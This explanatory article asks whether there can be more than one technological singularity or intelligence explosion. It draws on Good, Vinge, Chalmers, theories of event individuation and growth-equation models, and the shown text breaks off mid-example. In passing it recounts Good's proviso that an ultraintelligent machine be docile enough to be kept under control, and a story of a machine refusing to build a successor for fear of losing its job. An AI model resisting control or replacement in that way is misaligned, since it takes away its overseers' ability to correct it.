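# Whether There Can Be More Than One Technological Singularity or Intelligence Explosion

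## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by accelerating technology. In most versions, the cause is the arrival of machines or technologically enhanced people with greater than human intelligence. An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, meaning rapid, escalating growth in machine intelligence driven by machines that design better machines. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and most speak of "the" singularity, as though there could be only one. Whether there could be more than one is unsettled. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, lists uniqueness among the basic points on which accounts of the singularity disagree, along with its causes, its timescale and whether it is an event or a period.

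Some of the disagreement arises because the terms come from three texts, dated 1958, 1965 and 1993, that make different claims.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The oldest of these texts is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, died in 1957. It includes one sentence in which Ulam recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. The sentence gives no mechanism or date and doesn't mention thinking machines. Because it is a paraphrase, we can't tell how much weight von Neumann put on the word "singularity". The remark may have been only a mathematician's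 figure of speech, since "essential singularity" is a term in complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value.

A mechanism arrived seven years later. The statistician Irving John Good wanted to know what a machine cleverer than any human would be worth, given that it would cost a great deal to build. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

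1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

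Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears losing its job. He thought this would not stop the process, because the machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The process can therefore involve a long series of separate machines or one machine that keeps changing. He also expected little pause at the human level. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellectual abilities, he thought, about twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. He put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000 at better than even, but none was built by then.

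Step 4 does not fully explain why the improvement should repeat. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, the one it designs will be more intelligent than it is, and the same reasoning applies to that second machine. Chalmers concluded that we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, as long as every machine does what it is capable of. He broke the forecast into three premises: that there will be AI of at least human level, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will soon follow, and that AI as far above that human as the human is above a mouse will follow soon after. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination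 and active prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers adopts as a simplification.

Even with these repairs, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines is not necessarily an explosion. If each gain in intelligence were half the previous one, intelligence would rise at every step but never pass a fixed ceiling, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore needs a further assumption about the size of the gains.

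It was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, who joined the word "singularity" to the idea of superhuman minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes an interview in which he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" once people had created intelligences greater than their own. Wider circulation came with an essay for a NASA symposium ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there:

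- computers might become superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users;
- the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman;
- biologists might improve the human brain.

Once minds of this kind drove progress, they would create even more intelligent ones in even less time, and people's existing models of the future would stop working.

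Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from those of his predecessors. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". He thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not faced what it meant for people. Vinge said that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

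Ulam recalled von Neumann speaking of a break that technology in general seemed to be approaching. Good described a process that would carry machine intelligence far past the human level. Vinge predicted that superhuman minds, whatever their source, would cause the break. A technology that overturned human life without producing a superhuman mind could fit von Neumann's description but not Vinge's, so the number of singularities depends on which definition is used.

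The later literature adds two terms. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. It is another name for Good's loop, which is a feedback loop, meaning that its output strengthens its own input. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts for years and whose start and finish people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Recursive self-improvement could in principle continue for a long time with small gains and never produce a takeoff.

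### The argument from the word

One quick argument that there could be several singularities starts from the word's origin and needs no theory of AI. Vinge's 2005 notes give two sources for his choice of name. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where something loses a regularity it has elsewhere, though he added that nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

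In both fields, it is ordinary to have more than one singularity. The function tan x, for example, has infinitely many, all of the same kind. It equals sin x divided by cos x, and cos x is zero at every odd multiple of π/2. As x approaches any of these points from either side, the denominator shrinks to zero while the numerator does not, so the magnitude of tan x grows without limit. The singularities are π apart, and the graph is smooth between them.

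General relativity, the standard theory of gravity, also allows many singularities, because it predicts a point of infinite density at the centre of a black hole and the universe contains a great many black holes. According to a page from the Institute for Advanced Study, physicists use "singularities" as shorthand for inner cores that nobody yet understands and that a better theory would probably show not to be singular. Eden thinks that the technological metaphor comes from black holes, not mathematics. Vinge's *Omni* piece supports this view, since it compares the coming transition to the knotted space-time at a black hole's centre. The metaphor's origin makes no difference to counting, since both sources allow more than one singularity.

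The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the plural for human affairs as early as 1873. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes an essay from that year in which he wrote of "singular points", where an influence too small to notice has enormous results. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight and a word that starts a war. Maxwell was describing instability, which is a different idea from Vinge's, but he plainly thought life was full of such points.

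Outside the sciences, however, "singularity" usually means the quality of being one of a kind. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) puts that meaning ahead of the technical ones. Vinge said he had borrowed a different sense, but a reader who knows only the everyday one could easily take uniqueness to be part of the concept.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that "several singularities" is not a contradiction in terms. It does not support the claim that several have occurred or will. A noun can have a plural even when there are not several of the thing, as "unicorns" does. In mathematics, the number of singularities depends on the function: on the number line, sin x has none, 1/x has one, and tan x has infinitely many. Cosmologists who speak of "the initial singularity" at the Big Bang likewise have physical reasons for using the singular, based on the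 expansion of the universe. A claim about the number of singularities in human history would need reasons of the same kind, not just the meaning of the word.

Much of the impression that there can be only one singularity comes from the definite article. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction marks the noun as "usually with *the*". In his 1993 essay, Vinge first proposes to call the event "a singularity", and then, in brackets, "the Singularity" for the purposes of that paper. He did this for convenience, as people say "the election" in an election year without meaning that there will never be another. Later writers kept the capital letter and the article but mostly dropped the qualification that the name was for that paper.

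Good's phrase about the last invention has more substance, but its meaning is also narrower than it seems, since it covers only what people will *need* to invent. Good expected inventing to continue, and wrote that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", on principles he did not try to guess. One of those later inventions could set off another explosion without contradicting his argument. The phrase also depends on the machine being docile, because people may otherwise badly need another invention. People often leave out this condition when they repeat the phrase. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, and Good himself omits it when he restates the point in his conclusions.

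Good's "last invention" claim doesn't imply that there could be only one explosion. That conclusion needs an extra premise, for instance that the first explosion would exhaust the room for improvement, or that whoever controlled it could stop everyone else. Either premise might be true, but Good's argument includes neither.

### Before, at once and after

"Could there be more than one?" is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

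One question is whether there have been singularities before, and the evidence for this comes from economic records, archaeology and fossils. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) offered two precedents. He had long thought the best one was the rise of humans among the animals, but had come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be closer. He called these events analogues but did not call them singularities. He also held that the coming change would differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution and the invention of agriculture, because the leading minds afterwards would be beyond human understanding.

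Another question is whether several could happen at once, in rival laboratories or countries, or through unrelated technologies. Utopia or Dystopia's *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?* considers the case of unrelated technologies and suggests that differences in regulation might produce it. The essay is deeply sceptical of the whole idea of a singularity and reports finding no earlier discussion of this case. In his 2010 notes, Vinge also asks what would follow if most or all of the routes on his list succeeded.

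The remaining question is whether another singularity could follow the next one. The Utopia or Dystopia essay also describes a scenario in which digital computers bring about one singularity, and the resulting AIs design quantum computers that bring about a second. Much depends on whether the first explosion would stop short of what is physically possible and whether anything could restart it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could believe that the rise of humans was a singularity and that the next one will be the last, or that there have been no singularities so far but there will be several.

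The answers also vary with what one is counting. Chalmers noted that writers use "singularity" loosely, for rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He himself kept the word for Good's loop. Economists have added a further use, which leaves four main senses:

- **An infinite growth curve:** a date at which an equation for some growing quantity, such as population or economic output, gives an infinite value.
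- **A limit on prediction:** a point in the future beyond which people cannot foresee what will happen.
- **A jump in the growth rate:** a fairly sudden move from one steady rate of economic growth to a much faster one, the sense the economist Robin Hanson uses.
- **A loop of self-improvement:** an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next.

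## How to tell one explosion from two

Someone who has chosen a definition of "singularity", such as Good's loop of self-improvement, still has to decide where one explosion stops and the next begins. This is a problem of individuation, the philosophical question of what makes something one thing, distinct from others of its kind. Philosophers have worked on it mostly for ordinary events such as stabbings, strolls and falls.

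### Three tests for sameness

Davidson (1969), in *The Individuation of Events*, argued that when Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, the stabbing and the killing were one event, which people can describe either by what Brutus did or by what it led to. He applied the same view to a murderer who pours poison into a spaceship's water tank while the ship is on Earth. The traveller drinks the water and dies on reaching Mars. For Davidson the pouring is the killing, so the killing was over long before the victim died. He thought this sounds odd mainly because nobody is likely to call the pouring a killing until someone has died from it.

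The test that he proposed is that events are the same if and only if they have exactly the same causes and the same effects. For any events x and y:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z).

The standard objection is that this test is circular, because causes and effects are themselves events. To find out whether x and y have the same cause, we must already be able to tell whether their causes are one event. Applying the test to those causes means comparing their effects, which include x and y. Davidson had noticed "an air of circularity" and replied that no identity sign appears on the right-hand side of the formula. That is true, but z still ranges over events, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* points out. The logician W. V. O. Quine also criticised the test, and in a later reply to him Davidson agreed that it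 was "radically unsatisfactory" and gave it up.

Quine's own test, which Davidson then preferred, is that events are the same if they occupy the same place at the same time. This avoids the circle but counts too many different events as one. Davidson had given the best-known example. Suppose a metal ball warms up and turns through 35 degrees during the same minute. The warming and the turning occupy the same place at the same time, so on Quine's test they are one event, though most people would say that two different things happened to the ball. Davidson suggested that both might really be the history of the ball's particles during that minute. The Internet Encyclopedia answers that the random jiggling of molecules in a warming ball is a different kind of motion from rotation, even if the same molecules are doing both. In *Précis of Events and their Names*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett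 drew the more absurd consequence that a swim could be the same event as the onset of a cold, and the onset of the cold might then have been done in backstroke.

Jaegwon Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time, and he counted events as the same only if the object, the property and the time all match. Turning and warming are different properties, so a ball that turns while it warms undergoes two events. But the test also counts more than one event where people see only one. Being a stabbing and being a killing are different properties, so Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar count as two events. A man's stroll may even be a different event from his leisurely stroll. Kim replied that the leisurely stroll includes the stroll, as a table includes its top. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a table also has legs, whereas the stroll and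 the leisurely stroll occupy exactly the same place and time.

The same difficulty appears in an example from Bennett's *What Events Are*, in which blustery winds blow a sparrow about as it falls. There is one fall, and its irregularity is a feature of it, but the fact that the sparrow fell is different from the fact that it fell irregularly. Bennett was arguing that events are not facts. The example also counts against Kim, whose theory makes events almost as finely divided as facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002).

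The time in Kim's test also needs careful handling, because Kim accepted that an event could have happened a little earlier or later than it did. Lewis (1986), in *Events*, described a patient who would have died at 4:08 but whose doctor kept him alive until 4:12. Lewis objected that if the exact time were essential to the death, the doctor would have caused a death that would not otherwise have occurred. Similarly, a government that delayed an explosion by a month would not have prevented one explosion and caused another.

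### Four invented cases

Applying these tests to AI is new, and the cases and verdicts below do not come from the philosophers who devised the tests.

- Two laboratories with no contact between them each start a self-improvement loop in the same month.
- One laboratory starts a loop, and a second laboratory obtains a copy of its system and starts a loop of its own from there.
- One laboratory's system improves rapidly, stalls for ten years, and then accelerates again on a new kind of chip.
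- A system that has been improving its own software moves on, without a pause, to designing and making better chips.

The isolated laboratories are an easy case because their loops are distinct under all three tests. The loops may share many causes, such as published research, but Davidson's test requires *exactly* the same causes for them to be one, and each loop has some that the other lacks, including the decisions of its own staff. The loops also run in different places and on different machines.

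In the case of the copied system, the two loops are distinct events by Davidson's test. The first helped to cause the second, since without it there would have been no system to copy. If they were the same event, that event would have helped to cause itself, which no event does. The loops are also distinct by Kim's test, whether "the object" is a set of machines or the program. Each loop has its own set of machines, and although both laboratories have the same program, the second loop starts later.

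The stalled system's two bursts are separate events by Quine's and Kim's tests because they happen ten years apart, and by Davidson's because the new chip is a cause of only the second. The tests might disagree only about the move from software to chips. Improving a program and improving a chip are different properties with different effects, so they are separate events by Kim's and Davidson's tests. But if both kinds of improvement went on in the same machines during the same weeks, they would be one event by Quine's test, as the ball's turning and warming are.

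So far the tests have found distinct events almost everywhere, which should make us suspicious. The first and last hours of a single explosion also have different causes and happen at different times, so they are distinct events, but nobody would call them two explosions. Events can have other events as parts, and Davidson allowed that there may be gaps between the parts, as in a chess tournament or a war. A play can continue after the interval, and a dice game can break up and start again elsewhere with new players. It is unclear how far this goes. Lewis asked whether a whole season of Australian football, scattered over various parks and afternoons, is one event, and found that "Intuition is silent".

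Davidson saw that such tests fall short because they don't say what counts as one event. The question of how many events took place between Easter and Christmas has no answer, and neither does the question of how many material objects are in a room. People can count wars, eclipses and rings of a bell because each of these kinds comes with some idea of what counts as one. Davidson later called it a mild paradox that Quine's very clear test for objects gives no way to count them, while the much vaguer idea of a table lets people count tables fairly well.

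"Intelligence explosion" therefore needs its own counting rule. A natural one, based on Good's loop, is that two runs of growth belong to the same explosion as long as the gains from one keep feeding the other without a break. The last column of the table applies this rule, and the other columns compare the two runs, or the two stages, in each case.

| Case | Same causes and effects? | Same place and time? | Same object, property and time? | Number of explosions |
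|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated laboratories | No | No | No | Two |
| Copied system | No | No | No | Two, with a common origin |
| Stalled system | No | No | No | Two, if the new chip came from outside the loop |
| Software, then chips | No | Only where the stages overlap | No | One, in two stages |

In the case of the copy, gains pass from one laboratory to the other only once, when the copy is made. If the laboratories kept exchanging improvements, they would in effect be running a single loop, and there would be one explosion instead of two.

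The case of the stalled system is harder because the answer depends on what happened during the ten years. If engineers elsewhere developed the chip for some other purpose, nothing was continuing the first explosion in the meantime, so the restart was a new explosion that began with an old system. If the stalled system spent the decade designing the chip, it was still improving itself, though very slowly, so there was only one explosion.

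The length of the pause also matters, but only relative to the loop's generation time, which is the time one cycle takes. Ten years is a very long interruption for a software loop that takes a week, but much less significant for a loop that needs a new chip factory each cycle.

### What a definition has to fix

Among other things, this rule doesn't specify what has to grow or by how much. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) found in *Singularity Hypotheses* that accounts of the singularity share acceleration and discontinuity, despite their disagreements. They treated the two together as necessary and sufficient for a text to be about a technological singularity. Thorstad (2024), who doubts that any intelligence explosion will happen, followed them in *Against the singularity hypothesis* but listed the growing quantity separately. In his version, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, predicts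 that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Choosing a different quantity, or a different standard for acceleration or discontinuity, can change the number of singularities.

Writers have proposed very different quantities, including computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output and, in Thorstad's case, the general intelligence of artificial agents. Eden and colleagues asked their contributors whether it makes sense to speak of several singularities, and whether chess, face recognition or driving might each have its own. If each skill counts as a separate quantity, there could be as many singularities as skills.

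Combining quantities can instead make two leaps look like one. Suppose software becomes 100 times as efficient in one year and then levels off, and chips become 100 times as fast in the next. Plotted separately, software and chips each show one leap. But a system's capability may depend on efficiency multiplied by speed, and that product rises 10,000-fold over the two years in a single climb.

Even "accelerating" has two meanings. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units gained, from relative growth, the percentage gained. A quantity that doubles every two years goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and after twenty years it has grown about a thousandfold. Its absolute growth accelerates throughout, but its relative growth stays at 100 percent every two years. Those twenty years could therefore count as one explosion or none, depending on which measure is used.

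The threshold for a discontinuity causes even more trouble. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set it at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of intelligence. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse gives no number. An example using the stalled system helps show what difference the threshold makes, assuming for the sake of argument that intelligence has a scale on which such multiples are meaningful. If the system starts at the human level, reaches 50 times that level in its first burst, and reaches 5,000 times that level in its second, the first burst is a 50-fold gain and the second a 100-fold gain.

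- If an explosion requires at least a tenfold gain in one burst, there are two.
- If it requires a hundredfold gain, there is one, and it is the second burst.
- If it requires a thousandfold gain, there are none, unless the bursts count as parts of a single process, which makes one.

These thresholds all concern the size of a gain, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel's is a fixed level, and a quantity that never falls can pass a fixed level only once. Defining the singularity as the moment when machine intelligence first reaches 100 times the human level therefore guarantees that there will be at most one. This limit follows from the definition, so it is not evidence about AI.

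The count also depends on the area covered, which the three-part definition does not mention. If we count firm by firm, the two isolated laboratories have an explosion each. If we measure the total machine intelligence on Earth, their two curves are added together, and since they began in the same month, the total may show only one upturn. If we count over the whole universe, Earth's first explosion might not be the first, because a civilisation on another planet might have had one long ago. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson takes this cosmic scale in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. He uses "singularity" for any major milestone in the evolution of complex systems since the Big Bang, and on that usage the coming one is neither more nor less significant than many before it. This requirement is much weaker than Thorstad's, so Chaisson finds more singularities.

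### Whether the number is only a convention

Historians have the same difficulty counting industrial revolutions. They usually place the first in Britain from the late eighteenth century, with steam engines, cotton mills and cheaper iron. Many add a second in the decades before 1914, with electricity, steel and chemicals. Some writers count the spread of computers as a third, and a few already speak of a fourth. But if an industrial revolution is the change from a mainly agricultural economy to a mainly industrial one, Britain had only one, and Belgium, Germany and Japan had their own.

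A high enough threshold removes the industrial revolution from the list. Eden and colleagues report that in 1970 the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler described the change to a knowledge-based society as the second great divide in human history, the first being the move from barbarism to civilisation.

The comparison also shows that the feeding rule is optional. Belgium's early factories relied on British machines and mechanics, much like the laboratory with the copied system. The second industrial revolution drew on the iron, engines and engineering skill of the first, with no clear gap between them, so it resembles the system that moves from software to chips. Under the rule, that is a single explosion, yet historians commonly speak of two industrial revolutions. Their count is also valid because they sort by technology, which for many purposes is more useful than sorting by loops.

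The number of explosions, taken by itself, seems to be a matter of words. Two people who agree about every date and every machine could still disagree on whether there had been one explosion or two, and no experiment would show which of them was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers hold a similar view about events in general. They think that whether "the stabbing" and "the killing" refer to one event is largely a question about how people use those phrases, and that no theory of what exists could settle it.

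But the count depends on facts as well as on convention. Mountaineers must decide how far the ground has to drop between two summits for them to be separate mountains, and any figure they choose is somewhat arbitrary. Once they have chosen it, the number of mountains in a range depends on the shape of the ground, and people can be wrong about it. Similarly, once a convention for counting intelligence explosions is chosen, the number depends on what caused what, whether the loops were independent, and whether growth really stopped.

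Lewis's theory of causation offers a test for independence. Roughly, one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other, so we can ask whether the second laboratory's loop would have started if the first's had not. In the case of the isolated laboratories, it would have. In the case of the laboratory with the copy, it would not, or at least not then and not with that system. Under the feeding rule, both cases contain two explosions, but a hidden flaw in the original system would also be in the copy, while the isolated laboratories would have to make the same mistake separately. The length of an interruption does not depend on the counting rule either. A ten-year stall would give people ten years to prepare for the next burst, whether they called it a second explosion or the rest of the first, while a system that went straight from software to chips would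 give them no such time.

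## When a growth curve runs to infinity

In its strictest sense, a singularity is a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity or a vertical asymptote, because the curve on the graph climbs ever closer to an upright line. Many models of an intelligence explosion use some version of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the growing quantity, such as the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. If r = 0, A grows at a constant speed. If r = 1, the speed is proportional to A, and the solution is exponential growth from a starting value A₀:

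A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

A then doubles at regular intervals. It becomes very large, but it is finite on every date.

If r = 2, doubling A makes it grow four times as fast. Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kA² by A² and integrating gives 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt, so that

A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)

The denominator falls to zero at t∗ = 1/(kA₀), and A passes every finite value before then. Suppose A₀ is 1 and k is 0.1 per year. A reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. This curve is a hyperbola. Any r above 1 gives a singularity, at t∗ = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)).

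In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cited this forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* a month before that date, which has now passed without the population becoming infinite.

Researchers now apply the same mathematics to software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI did all the work of AI research, the exponent would be about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 percent as long as the last. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling took 4.5 months, the curve would reach infinity after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not forecast this. They say the model breaks down in the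 limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The exponent is also uncertain, because it rests on estimates for three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90 percent range includes values too low for any acceleration.

### Why one curve has only one

The formula for r = 2 still gives values after the singularity, but they make no sense. In the ten-year example, A is −10 in year eleven, and an AI system cannot have negative capability. The values after year ten lie on a separate branch of the hyperbola, which a process that only grows cannot reach.

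*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), illustrates the same point with a function that has infinitely many singularities. Moravec assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge, W, so total computing power is W². If computers add knowledge at a rate equal to their power, and people add it at a steady rate of 1, then dW/dt = 1 + W². The solution that starts from W = 0 is W = tan t. Moravec remarked that it "has lots of singularities" and said he liked the one at t = π/2.

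His imaginary world would reach only the singularity at π/2. Just after that point, tan t is an enormous negative number, so the world would have to jump from unlimited knowledge to an unlimited shortage of it and then climb back. The function has other singularities, but they aren't part of the history it describes. A forecast should therefore count only the singularities that the process can reach.

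A steadily rising quantity can exceed every finite number only once, whatever equation it follows, because it would have to come down before it could do so again.

The model that Li and colleagues studied includes chance, but each run still has at most one explosion because the model leaves everything after the first undefined. Ideas arrive at random moments, each idea multiplies capability, and a more capable system has ideas more often. The date of the explosion therefore varies between runs. If every idea doubles capability, the average date is still 19 months away, but the middle 90 percent of outcomes range from about 10 to 32 months.

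A second singularity therefore needs new conditions, such as a fresh starting value or a different equation.

### Cities that keep resetting the clock

The best-known model with new conditions of this kind is about cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, began with the way a city's resources and output, Y, vary with its population, N:

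Y = Y₀N^β

Y₀ is a constant, and the exponent β shows whether big cities have more or less per person than small ones. To find β, they collected data on hundreds of urban areas, mostly in the United States, with some in Europe and China. The last column of the table uses some of their exponents to show the effect of doubling the population.

| Quantity | Country and year | Exponent β | A city twice as large has |
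|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in private research and development | US, 2002 | 1.34 | 2.53 times as many |
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | 2.23 times as many |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | 2.17 times as much |
| Homes | US, 1990 | 1.00 | Twice as many |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | 1.71 times as many |

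Quantities that depend on people meeting one another, whether beneficial or harmful, have exponents of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Individual needs such as housing have exponents near 1, and infrastructure has exponents near 0.8 because large cities can share it more efficiently.

The growth equation follows from a simple budget. A city spends its resources on keeping its present inhabitants, at a cost of R per person per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. So Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt), which rearranges to

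dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, upkeep catches up with resources and the population levels off, much as an animal stops growing when it reaches adult size. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, resources outrun upkeep, provided that the city starts out large enough for its resources to exceed its upkeep. The upkeep term then matters less and less, and the growth equation becomes almost exactly dN/dt = kN^β, with k = Y₀/E. This is the equation from the beginning of the section with an exponent above 1, so the population goes to infinity in a finite time.

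No city reaches an infinite population, because resources run out first. In the model, growth then gives way to stagnation and collapse unless a major innovation changes the constants in the equation. Such an innovation starts a new cycle from the city's present population, with a later date for its singularity. The city then needs another innovation before that date.

The cycles shorten because each begins with more people. When upkeep is small, the time from the start of a cycle to its singularity is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start. With β = 1.15, a city that has doubled in size has about 10 percent less time to produce its next innovation, and one that has grown tenfold about 29 percent less. Bettencourt and colleagues put the time at a few decades for a large city. *Why are large cities faster?* (2008), a later paper by three of them, estimates that the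 cycles are now shorter than a human lifetime.

This model contains a series of predicted singularities, but an innovation cancels each one before the city reaches it. In the words of the 2007 paper, "the singularity is never reached". The series depends on this, because a city that failed to avoid a singularity would collapse and might never start another cycle.

The evidence for the cycles is suggestive but thin. New York's population had several bursts of faster-than-exponential growth, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns between them. The equation fits these bursts well with β = 1.09, but New York is only one city. The exponents in the table come from comparing different cities at about the same time, which is not the same as following one city as it grows. Large cities may have more patents partly because inventors move to them, and not every city can grow by attracting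 inventors from the others.

The measurements also depend on which places count as cities. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, a 2015 study, found an exponent above 1 for patents when it included every city of more than 10,000 people. With a minimum of 50,000, the data were compatible with an exponent of exactly 1. If the true exponent for a city's resources is 1, the city grows exponentially and has no singularities to avoid.

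Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the city-growth model to a whole planet, reasoning that the internet may be turning the world into a single city. They expect that a civilisation will eventually be unable to avoid these singularities, because each innovation will take longer to produce than the time left for it. They call the resulting collapse "asymptotic burnout".

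They also conclude that the lengths of the cycles add up to a finite total only if β is above 2. This is correct if the population grows by the same number of people in each cycle. If it grows by the same percentage, the total is finite for any β above 1. Suppose β is 1.15, the population doubles in every cycle, and the first cycle lasts 30 years. Each cycle is then about 90 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into about 300 years. The civilisation would have postponed its singularities but would still face another one, a date by which it would need to have made infinitely many major innovations.

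### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Every process described so far that outpaced exponential growth has had a singularity, because of the equation dA/dt = kA^r. Under other equations, faster-than-exponential growth need not produce one. For example, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models new inventions as combinations of old ones. In this model, singularities can appear under some conditions when old inventions remain available.

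The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what a singularity requires. He replaces kA^r with any positive function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to gain a small amount dA is then dA/f(A), and adding up these times from A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The growth curve has a singularity if this total is finite. For f(A) = kA², the total is 1/(kA₀), as before. For f(A) = kA, the total is infinite, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

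The case f(A) = A log A lies between these. Growth is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, but A does not reach infinity in finite time. The time needed to reach a given A grows as log(log A), which is only about 5.4 when A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros but has no upper limit. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 10, it rises to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, at equal intervals of about 0.69 units of time.

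Ord suggests that AI research might grow in this way if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. But the range of such functions is narrow, and replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 is enough to produce a singularity again.

Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of the singularity, preferred this kind of growth because it stays finite. In a 2003 discussion that Ord quotes, Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce "infinite knowledge". His book *The Singularity Is Near* also says that growth rates "will still be finite", so the singularity in its title is not one in the strict mathematical sense.

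The case against infinity is much stronger once we account for the time that improvements take. The equations above treat growth as continuous, as though each gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with its successor, so every round of the loop has a generation time.

Suppose that each round adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after the fifth round it is more than 3.2 million. If every round takes a year, or any other fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become. In the continuous equation with the same numbers, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at the end of the first year.

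For Ord, growth in separate rounds therefore has a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** A eventually rises above every finite level.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet this condition because their sum never exceeds 2, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on has no limit. Halving the waiting time in each round therefore makes a singularity possible, although halving the gain in intelligence would put a ceiling on intelligence. The gains do not have to grow. Adding 1 to A in each round is enough if the rounds speed up fast enough, but even multiplying A by 2^A in each round is not enough if they don't.

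The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

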